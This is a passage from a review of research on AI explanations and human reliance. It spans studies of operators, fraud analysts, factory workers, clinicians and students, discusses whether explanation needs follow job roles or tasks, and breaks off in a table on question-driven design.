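The formula also shows how accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, people using one interface followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another interface, they followed 77.4% of the right advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice. People were more willing to follow the AI with the second interface, and because the AI was usually right, their share of correct responses rose from about 62% to 67%. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same change would have lowered that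 share slightly. The researchers concluded that richer interfaces did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,855 diagnoses by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, but lowered it when the AI was wrong.

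### Three tests with control-room operators

*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of testing explanations with 14 control-room operators, eight from a mine and six from a pulp mill. Its forecasting dashboard and test arrangements match those in Zhang and colleagues' study of a copper mine and a pulp mill, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same sessions.

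In the subjective comparison, operators looked at one explanation at a time and described aloud what they thought it showed, then compared them all. Because nobody had explained the screen first, the researchers could see where people with little knowledge of AI misunderstood the feature weights. They also learned that a display of the model's attention to each sensor at each moment mostly repeated those weights. But because the operators eventually saw all the explanations together, the researchers couldn't tell from this test which one was most useful.

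Forward simulation tests understanding by asking people to predict the model's output. The researchers covered a new forecast with a piece of paper, left the explanations visible, and asked each operator to point to where the forecast would be. Only 4 of 13 operators used the explanations to do this. The others looked at the sensors they normally rely on and predicted what the process would do, as they do every day at work. (The paper counts seven pulp-mill operators and six from the mine in this test, which doesn't match the number of participants from each site.)

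An operator can therefore give the right answer in this test without understanding the model. If the model correctly forecasts a Kappa number of 34, an operator who knows the process can arrive at 34 by predicting the process instead. Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing right and wrong forecasts in future tests. When the forecast is wrong, someone who predicts the process will give a different answer from someone who predicts the model.

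To measure satisfaction, the researchers interviewed the operators, watched them work, and gave them a short questionnaire. These showed that all eight mine operators had struggled to find the information they wanted during forward simulation, and follow-up questions showed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally check.

None of the three tests measured whether operators followed good forecasts, rejected bad ones or ran the process better. The team was testing ways to evaluate explanations. The results can help redesign the dashboard, but they can't show whether a plant should install it.

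### What should researchers measure?

*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, where researchers tried to agree on standard ways to evaluate explanations. One speaker had found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations in 160 publications, with overlapping definitions and different names for the same property. Stumpf complained that many studies of explanations never test them on people.

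The seminar's report recommends measuring how well people understand a system separately from how well they think they do, since people who wrongly think they understand it can end up overusing it. The report also separates trust, which people report, from reliance, which researchers can observe. Researchers can measure reliance, for example, by recording a person's first answer, showing them the AI's answer, and counting how often they switch.

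The participants disagreed about how much an explanation has to reflect the model. One part of the report argues that researchers should check an explanation's fidelity before testing it on users. But Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that conclusion. Such an argument could hide a spurious correlation from a data scientist. But if the argument is sound, an operator who only wants to know whether a bearing is worn might find it more useful than a faithful account of a strange calculation.

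The report also matches measures to purposes. An auditor needs to understand the system, so fidelity matters more than how well people and the AI perform together. For everyday decisions, this joint performance is often the main goal, but the report leaves its definition open because tasks differ so much. This is sensible, although researchers studying the same task can then choose different measures and reach different conclusions.

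### Fluent explanations and stated probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence and accuracy separately. In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph from a large language model or a heatmap.

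| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

A second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked without the AI. The other four each saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the model's probability for each option. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The researchers counted a recovery when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

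Students with written explanations recovered from the AI's errors in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for those with probabilities. The students with written explanations also followed more of the AI's right answers (84.2% compared with 75.8%).

According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was called *The Persuasion Paradox* and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision with a new title and a more cautious conclusion. The two recovery rates stayed the same, but the revision reports that recovery did not differ significantly across the four AI-supported groups (p = .055). If the type of support made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 5.5% of such experiments, slightly above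 the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

Narrowly missing that limit doesn't show that the groups were equally good at catching errors. The experiment was small, and the researchers hadn't calculated in advance how many people they needed. But 16.2% and 37.5% are the lowest and highest of four results, and comparing the extremes tends to exaggerate a difference.

The two groups also used different AI models. The written explanations accompanied answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle. Some of DCNet's wrong answers may have been easier to reject, regardless of what the students saw beside them. Overall accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in all four groups with AI support, and did not differ significantly between them.

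Written explanations did much better in the third experiment, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six out of ten questions.

| Support | Right answers followed | Errors recovered | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
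| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students with the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups, and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Probabilities helped little, perhaps because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

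### Fraud analysts at work

Professionals doing a familiar task might use explanations better than students solving puzzles. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three analysts who review an online retailer's suspicious orders. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's fraud score, and finally both with one of three kinds of feature attribution: SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

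Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts but made it more realistic. This time 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real reviews, compared with half in the first study. Analysts could also pass a difficult order to a senior colleague. The researchers added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and one listing irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

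| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: time | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
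| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In the first study, the analysts were less accurate when they saw the score. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but this gain was not statistically significant and did not reappear in the second study. In that study, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, and adding explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions.

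The last column shows why accuracy is a poor measure for this job. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time but miss all the fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the revenue lost through wrong decisions. By their figures, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking an honest $100 order costs $80 on average, because some customers pay another way and most come back. The analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, though the differences in loss were too small to be conclusive.

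The analysts felt more confident with the explanations, reporting that they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions, depending on the method, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. They rated the fake explanations much lower for quality of information, so they could tell something was wrong. But they performed about as well with the fake explanations as with the real ones.

Both studies depend on the same three people. In the second, the analysts saw each type of explanation in turn, with the fake ones last, and by then they may have learned to ignore explanations altogether. The results are still a strong reason not to judge an explanation by how confident it makes people feel.

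### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which tested the available workers from one shift at a Siemens electronics plant. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 products for missing, wrong or faulty components. Together they made 9,600 assessments, which implies 48 workers.

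All the workers saw a picture of a defect-free product and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The task copied a real inspection job at Siemens, where workers commonly use such reference pictures. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI had located a possible defect. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

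| | Workers: score only | Workers: score and heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on defective products and accuracy on sound ones, so a worker can't score well by approving everything. In the factory, heatmaps improved both kinds of reliance. Workers with heatmaps also caught 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for those without. Both groups spent about five seconds on each picture.

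The radiologists did better with heatmaps because they followed more of the right predictions. They also overruled slightly fewer of the wrong ones, as in the invented example above, but here the gain outweighed the loss. Heatmaps were expected to help people reject wrong predictions, but they did so only in the factory.

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the products, so workers without heatmaps made its results worse. Workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI on average, and 73% of them beat it. A factory would have to decide whether that small improvement justified the labour, although people may also notice when dust or a change of lighting causes the model to make errors.

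Few studies find such a large benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people choosing between predefined answers. Compared with the AI's prediction alone, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If people's accuracy in a task typically varies by 10 percentage points, this gain is less than one point. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so choosing a different kind of explanation is unlikely to produce a large benefit by itself.

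### When the user can check the reason

The results make more sense if explanations help mainly when users can check them against something they know independently of the model. A Siemens worker who sees a highlighted component can compare it with the picture of a sound product. If the component is there and correctly fitted, the worker has a good reason to reject the prediction. A highlighted shadow on an X-ray is harder to check, because the radiologist still has to judge whether it is a lesion.

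The same idea fits Cohen and colleagues' results. A student can compare a written argument about an LSAT question with the words of the question. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, so the student has to picture the shapes before checking the explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the difference, but they can't isolate it because they changed the task, the AI model and the explanations together. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged factual claims with an AI's help, and some caught errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

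The fraud analysts had less to check. An attribution might show that the time since the customer's last order raised the score. They could already see that time on the screen, and confirming it wouldn't show whether this order was fraudulent. They told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions and whether the information was accurate. Either would have let them compare the model with something outside it.

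Checking the AI also has to be worth the effort. SmarterArticles describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on it depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. The researchers suggested that explanations in earlier studies may have failed because they did not make the AI easier to check. A control-room operator with several alarms sounding has less time to check than the people in these experiments had.

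*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* describes a simulated chocolate factory in which participants looked for faulty bars. The AI's highlights made them faster, but the effect on errors depended heavily on whether the AI's classification and highlights were accurate. Someone who checks only the highlighted area may overlook a broken bar elsewhere in the tray.

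The stated reason also has to be the model's real reason. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believes, even though the model works differently. Suppose the factory alarm relies mostly on whether it is the night shift, but the screen gives high vibration as the reason. The operator measures the vibration, finds it high, and wrongly concludes that the model's reasoning is sound.

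If the explanation for the alarm is "vibration is high, as it was before the worn bearing in March", an operator can take a reading with a handheld meter, listen to the machine and look up the March repair. "Vibration contributed 0.375" describes the model faithfully, but the operator can't check it against anything in the plant. Forecasts are harder to check than alarms. A pulp-mill operator can compare a Kappa forecast with current sensor readings, but may have to act well before a laboratory sample shows whether the forecast was right.

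## Do needs follow job titles?

Whether operators can check an explanation depends on what they know, and two people with the same job title may know very different things. A new operator who can't yet hear a bearing failing may need an explanation that a colleague with twenty years on the machine would find tedious. This is a problem for the division between engineers and the group of operators and supervisors, because it assumes that a person's job is a good guide to what they need.

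In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Harini Suresh and three colleagues argued against sorting people by role. The label "model consumer", for example, covers both doctors and patients, who differ widely in medical knowledge. They also objected to a single scale from novice to expert, because it ignores what people learn on the job. Sorting by role can also conflate what people know with what they need. Model builders, who know machine learning, are assigned debugging tools, but an auditor who knows much less about it might want the same detail.

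### Describing people by knowledge and goals

Suresh and colleagues describe a person's knowledge separately from the person's needs. They distinguish three types of knowledge:

- formal knowledge, which is theory from courses and textbooks;
- instrumental knowledge, which is skill with tools and methods and comes from practice;
- personal knowledge, such as memories of past events, tricks of the trade and values.

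Each type of knowledge can be about machine learning, the subject of the data (here, the machine and the plant), or the wider setting in which people use the system. That makes nine kinds, and a person can have any mix of them.

Needs have three levels. The highest level consists of two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives: improving the model, complying with rules, deciding how to act on its output, justifying an action, finding out what happens to one's own data, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. The lowest level consists of tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or learning where the model is weak. One task can serve several objectives. Knowing where the factory alarm is weak, for example, can help a data scientist repair it and an operator decide when to ignore it.

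Suppose two operators work on the machine with the alarm.

| Knowledge | Twenty years on the machine | First month on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, formal | Little theory of how bearings wear | A recent college course |
| Plant, instrumental | Uses the handheld vibration meter every week | Has used one in training |
| Plant, personal | Remembers the March breakdown and how the machine sounded | None yet |
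| Machine learning | None | Has seen feature attributions in a course |
| Wider setting | Knows how managers react to a needless stoppage | Uses chatbots at home |

When the alarm sounds, the experienced operator and the new operator have the same objective, to decide what to do about it, and the same task, to judge whether the prediction is reliable. A mention of the March breakdown may be enough for the experienced operator, while the new one needs the repair record and perhaps a recording of what a worn bearing sounds like. But the new operator may be the only one who can read "vibration 0.375, temperature 0.275" correctly.

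A week later, the experienced operator begins to suspect that the alarm misses faults after cold starts. The operator now wants to improve the model, and so needs to know how accurate it is after cold starts. Most role lists would include that information only for the data scientist. Suresh and colleagues argue that people on the ground are often better placed than developers to notice errors, because they live with the consequences.

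To test the scheme, the team used it to classify 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two members reading each one. Every kind of knowledge and every need appeared in more than one paper. Twenty-one papers discussed debugging or improving a model, but only seven discussed contesting a decision. The scheme can therefore describe the literature, but this is a fairly easy test because the team built it partly from the same literature. They did not test whether a person's knowledge predicts their needs better than their job title does. The scheme is also hard to use in full, since nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives give 63 pairs, too many for a factory to design a screen for each.

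A little evidence suggests that needs differ within one job. In the clinician interviews in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, two people said the need for an explanation depended on experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff. Six said it depended on how complex the patient's condition or the decision was. One nurse thought that assigning a bed might need less explanation than diagnosing a pneumonia that resembles another lung disease. At REHAU, by contrast, interviewees expected team leaders to want more detail than operators. The senior nurse's view and the REHAU view both make sense if junior staff need help with ordinary cases and senior staff mostly see the hard ones.

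### People who hold several roles

To learn what each group of stakeholders wants explained, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (*Explainable AI*, 2023) interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes. The researchers found the groups hard to separate. All but two interviewees had experience in more than one role. For example, a developer might once have been a user, or might also train other people.

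Only about half of the participants said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they usually got, although the researchers had expected everyone to want better explanations. Some didn't care how the system worked as long as it did the job, or were content to rely on a developer they trusted. Others wanted detailed technical explanations, including some in jobs where you wouldn't expect it.

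Individual participants didn't always give one answer, either. Four said that they or others had no need to examine the technical details, and eleven, by the researchers' count, said that they or others sometimes did. Two people said both, though they may have had different situations or different people in mind. Thirteen of the 18 participants talked about what somebody else needed, a weakness the study shares with the interviews at REHAU, where people answered on the operators' behalf.

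About two-thirds of the participants wanted to know about the data, such as what the developers had trained the system on and whether it matched the present situation. The Siemens data scientists had asked for much the same. Hoffman and colleagues also concluded that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. People who train users need this to teach them how quickly a situation can go beyond what the system handles well. In the researchers' example, a user who knows that machine translation has trouble with idioms can expect a bad translation before seeing it.

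An operator who troubleshoots could use the same kind of information. The invented factory model is right on 96.1% of ordinary cases but only 40% of cold starts. A data scientist can use those figures to decide what data to collect next, and an operator starting the machine on Monday morning can act on them immediately by inspecting it by hand for the first half hour. The figures are diagnostics in the engineer's sense, but understanding them requires no machine-learning training. The operator probably has no use for a list of 40 attributions for each missed fault.

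This extends Hoffman and colleagues' finding to people they hardly studied. Their 18 participants all had postgraduate degrees, and they found them through professional contacts. Four described themselves as end users, but that was not their main job.

The researchers used the interviews to compile a *Stakeholder Playbook* for developers, which lists what people in each role want explained, whom they need access to, and what the developer should be careful about. Developers, for instance, need access to people with experience of the work the AI is meant to support, and programme managers need access to vendors they can trust. The entries about access reflect how participants had learned. One had sat next to the developers and asked what he called dumb questions, and several preferred to change the inputs and see what happened. The playbook is still organised by stakeholder group, even though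 Hoffman and colleagues think roles are fluid. Job titles still seem useful, if only as a starting point for a developer's questions.

### What different groups say they want

Studies that compare two groups mostly measure preferences. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Do stakeholder needs differ?*, used scenarios to find out why clinicians and patients would want explanations from an AI system for health management. The motives differed, so the researchers designed one interface for each group. Both groups then chose between interfaces and commented on them, and their answers supported the tailored designs. These answers show what clinicians and patients liked, but not whether either group understood the AI better or made better decisions with its own interface.

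*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on the news site Bioengineer, describes another study of preferences, in which physicians and people standing in for patients considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. Satisfaction is a risky guide to what people need, because Tešić and Hahn found that counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend actions that might not work.

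Neither doctors nor patients build the model, so the two studies support dividing users into smaller groups but provide no direct evidence on whether engineers need something different from everyone else.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) comes closer to that question by reanalysing 2024 interviews about clinical decision support systems with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their normal work, while AI experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures. But the clinicians were describing information they would receive, and the experts were largely describing information they would provide, so their answers do not directly compare the needs of operators and engineers. For example, an expert who would give clinicians a table of accuracy figures has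 not necessarily said what an engineer needs to debug the model.

The clinicians' needs also differed by role and clinical situation. Some clinicians built practical expertise by experimenting with the AI, much as Hoffman's participants did. After a year of this, a clinician might want information that would have meant nothing to them on the first day.

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, compared ten machine-learning novices with ten experts. All 20 used DashAI, which lets people train models without programming, and saw the same three explanations:

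- a ranking of features by how much worse the model performs when the program shuffles each one's values;
- a plot of how the prediction changes with one feature;
- SHAP values for a single prediction.

Novices generally found the explanations useful, accurate and trustworthy, while experts were more critical of the explanations' detail and completeness. But the difference between the groups' overall scores on the satisfaction questionnaire was not statistically significant (p = .082). Novices also reported more trust in the system, but the answers to the trust questionnaire were too inconsistent to rely on heavily (their reliability was 0.60, and researchers usually want at least 0.70).

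In Abarca and colleagues' study, between 80% and 100% of participants completed each task that involved the explanations. These figures are for all 20 people together, so we can't compare how well novices and experts performed. Everyone saw the same explanations, so we also can't tell whether experts would have done better with more detail. The experts' complaints match those of the experienced data scientists in Naqvi and colleagues' study. The similar results are stronger evidence than either study alone, but both studies were small and involved people who were building or examining models, and neither "novice" group consisted of operators.

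### Similar priorities, different access

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of what different groups say they want. It surveyed 400 people about generative AI, such as chatbots. They included builders (developers and members of product teams) and policymakers (people who worked on AI regulation or advised on it). Participants rated the importance of 13 kinds of information, including sources, confidence levels, limits on use and independent audits, and said whether the AI tool they used provided each one.

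| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 250 | 94 | 56 |
| Average importance (0 to 100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average share reporting the information as available | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Said current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

All three groups gave almost the same ratings of importance, and most often chose accuracy and privacy as what mattered most in using AI. They differed on some lower-ranked priorities. One of these differences fits the usual division, with builders significantly more likely than end users to care about understanding how the system works. But the groups differed much more in what they thought they already had.

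End users may report that information is missing when it is published somewhere they would never look. Only 32% of end users knew about model cards, documents that describe a model's data, performance and limits, compared with 76% of builders. In that case, the remedy is to put the information on the screen rather than to write a new kind of explanation. The people in the survey may also have had different tools in mind when they reported what was available.

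Smith and colleagues first gave end users and builders the same low-stakes question and asked which three kinds of information would be most useful. In their answers, 12% of end users and 15% of builders included limits on use. When end users then considered a health question and builders had to choose an AI model for a product, the shares rose to 44% and 38%. These increases of 32 and 23 percentage points were much larger than the 3-point difference between the groups on the same task.

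Job title still mattered for some choices. On the low-stakes question, 72% of end users wanted sources, compared with 48% of builders. The groups are hard to compare on the more serious tasks because each group had a different one. The results do show that the same person can want different information when the task changes. A team leader who helps with a stopped machine in the morning and compares two alarm systems in the afternoon would probably need different information for each.

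### Does an AI background improve understanding?

Two people can want the same explanation and still interpret it differently. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, studied how people with and without a background in AI perceived several types of explanation. Both groups trusted numbers too much, but for different reasons. In an article about an earlier version of the study for the AI news site Synced, He (2021) adds that both groups found uses for the explanations that the designers hadn't intended. Both also liked explanations that seemed human, but disagreed about what made them seem human.

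People can trust a number in an explanation more than they should. In the factory alarm example, temperature's share of the same prediction fell from 0.275 to 0.028 when the background readings came from a hot hall. An operator may not know that someone had to choose those readings. A data scientist probably knows, but can still forget to check them.

Ehsan and colleagues mainly studied perceptions, so their results don't show which group understood the model better. The clearest comparison of understanding so far is by Naqvi and colleagues, whose novices did at least as well as the experts. Neither study gives much support to the common assumption that people who know machine learning can safely be given any explanation and left to work out what it means.

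### Whose decisions improve?

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured decisions. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten of them. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar photographs, or a written explanation from a large language model.

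The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help added to people's accuracy or took away from it.

| Shown to members of the public | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong. They came out ahead overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points on its right answers and cost 6.5 points on its wrong ones. The two effects cancel when

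4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a)

where a is the AI's accuracy. That gives a = 0.58. Below 58% accuracy, the public would do better without the written explanation, assuming they reacted to a worse AI in the same way.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely skin disease from a photograph, choosing from hundreds of possibilities. On their own, they were right 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. They gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, whereas the public gained more with the explanation. When the AI was wrong, it had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy.

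Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. That may be right, but wrong predictions can lower accuracy only when people abandon correct answers, and the physicians started with few. The public started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could drop much further. The difference between the physicians' results with the prediction alone and with a written explanation could also easily be chance (p = .268). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the published version, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone but doesn't mention that the difference could be chance.

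To compare people on the same task, the researchers gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Deferential participants were more common among students than among physicians, and among people who knew less about skin disease. But the label partly measures skill, because someone who can't diagnose a difficult case gets it wrong with or without the AI.

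Even so, the comparison is useful because the students and physicians had much of the same formal knowledge. For that reason, Suresh and colleagues had suggested that medical students could stand in for doctors in experiments. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this is unsafe to assume in a study of reliance, where clinical experience may matter more than what both groups learned from textbooks. A factory might likewise draw the wrong conclusions about its operators from an experiment with engineering students.

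In Zewe's article, Xu attributes the difference between the public and physicians to how they use explanations. He says a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a member of the public uses the explanation to form an opinion. If so, expertise should protect people less when the AI answers first, and there are signs of this. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis. This matters in a factory, where an alarm nearly always reaches operators before they have looked at the machine.

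### Which differences recur?

| Difference between groups | Where it appears | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| People who know AI ask for more technical information | Smith and colleagues; Mingels; Abarca and colleagues; Naqvi and colleagues | Preference |
| People with more domain expertise defer less to the AI | Xu and colleagues, in two comparisons | Decisions |
| Clinicians and patients want different explanations | Kim and colleagues; the study Bioengineer reported | Preference and satisfaction |
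| Patients' stand-ins are more satisfied with counterfactuals | The study Bioengineer reported | Satisfaction |
| Novices trust the system more | Abarca and colleagues, with 20 people | Self-reported trust |

The demand for technical information is the difference that recurs most often and best fits the division between engineers and other users. It appears in a large survey as well as in small studies, although Mingels's experts were partly describing what they would give to others. None of these studies found that engineers work better with detailed diagnostics while operators work better without them, and none compared data scientists, operators and supervisors using the same plant's model.

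A factory could test whether explanation needs depend on the job or the task by giving data scientists and operators two screens. The diagnostic screen would show accuracy on different slices of the data and full attributions, and the short screen would show a brief reason and a similar past case. Suppose the data scientists find 70% of planted faults with the diagnostic screen and 50% with the short one, while the operators judge 65% of alarms correctly with the diagnostic screen and 80% with the short one. These results wouldn't show whether the job or the task made the difference, because each group did a different task. The factory would also have to ask the data scientists to judge alarms and the operators to look for faults. If both groups judged alarms better with the short screen and found more faults with the diagnostic one, the factory should choose the screen by task rather than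 job title.

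## How can one system explain itself to engineers, operators and supervisors?

A system that gives people different screens for different tasks has to hold the evidence for all of them. In *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer describe a tool of this kind that they designed with industrial partners. Everyone starts from the same main screen, which shows the material, the machine settings and the model's prediction of how the finished part will turn out. The explanation page depends on the person's role. Machine operators get the shortest version because they only have time to catch obvious mistakes. Process experts get enough to check what the model has learned, and AI experts can open as many explanations as they like. The partners reviewed the design every two weeks for six months, but the researchers had not yet tested whether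 it helped anyone work better.

Mendoza and colleagues planned to produce these explanations with decision trees that imitate the model, using a shallow tree for a simple explanation and a deep tree for an accurate one. The two trees can disagree. On the night of the silent breakdown, a shallow tree that checked only for high vibration would have indicated an alarm, although none sounded. The data scientist's deeper tree would have matched the model and indicated no alarm, so the data scientist and the person using the shallow tree would have been discussing different models. It is safer to compute the evidence once and show each person as much of it as they need.

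### Starting with the work

Designers first have to find out what people do when an alarm sounds. Work domain analysis, which grew out of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's research on industrial control, describes a workplace at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Each level shows why the things in the level below are there and how the plant achieves what is described in the level above.

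For the factory machine, the top level is the goal of delivering good parts on time without injuring anyone. The second level covers the priorities people have to balance, such as output and repair costs, and the third covers the functions the machine has to perform, such as turning smoothly. The fourth level is the physical processes of friction, heat and wear, and the bottom level is the bearing, the fan and the two sensors. The alarm model has inputs from the sensors but none for wear or lubrication. An operator has to consider both when deciding whether to stop the machine, so the screen also needs to show information the model doesn't use, such as the date of the last greasing.

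The analysis describes the plant in general, so designers also have to watch several shifts and ask people to go through a recent alarm step by step: who heard it, what they checked first, whom they called and how long they had.

### Writing down the questions

The next step is to collect the questions people would ask the system. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a question bank by listing the existing explanation methods, writing down the questions each could answer, and adding questions about the data, the output and the model's performance. They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about what users of their AI products wanted to know.

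The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the question bank's nine categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 led to new entries, including ones about how the system changes over time, what a term means, and what happened to other people in the same situation.

The designers ranked questions about why the system gave a particular result near the top. They ranked questions about performance near the bottom, especially for users without an AI background, because an accuracy figure didn't tell people whether the system was good enough for their purpose. One designer said that users of a tool that predicted late deliveries needed to know the reason for a delay, because they could do nothing about the weather but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. These are designers' accounts of what users want,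 all from one company, so they are a good source of questions but weaker evidence about which ones matter most.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the bank into a procedure with four steps:

1. Ask users what the system would have to answer to be useful, why they would ask, and what a good answer would look like.
2. Group the questions, choose the most important groups, and write down what the answers must achieve.
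3. Match each group to a method, with designers and data scientists working together.
4. Build a first version, test it against those requirements, and improve it.

A project to predict which patients would need unplanned hospital care used this procedure. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each. The person who asked 12 had a lot of experience with AI. The procedure allows teams to rank groups of questions by size, which gives more weight to people who already know what to ask. A factory that pooled everyone's questions could easily end up with forty from the data scientist and two from the operator, and build a screen that doesn't meet the operator's needs. It should rank the questions separately for each group of users.

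### Matching questions to methods

The table follows the matching guide that Liao and colleagues provide, with examples from the alarm.

| Question | Possible method | Answer for the factory alarm |
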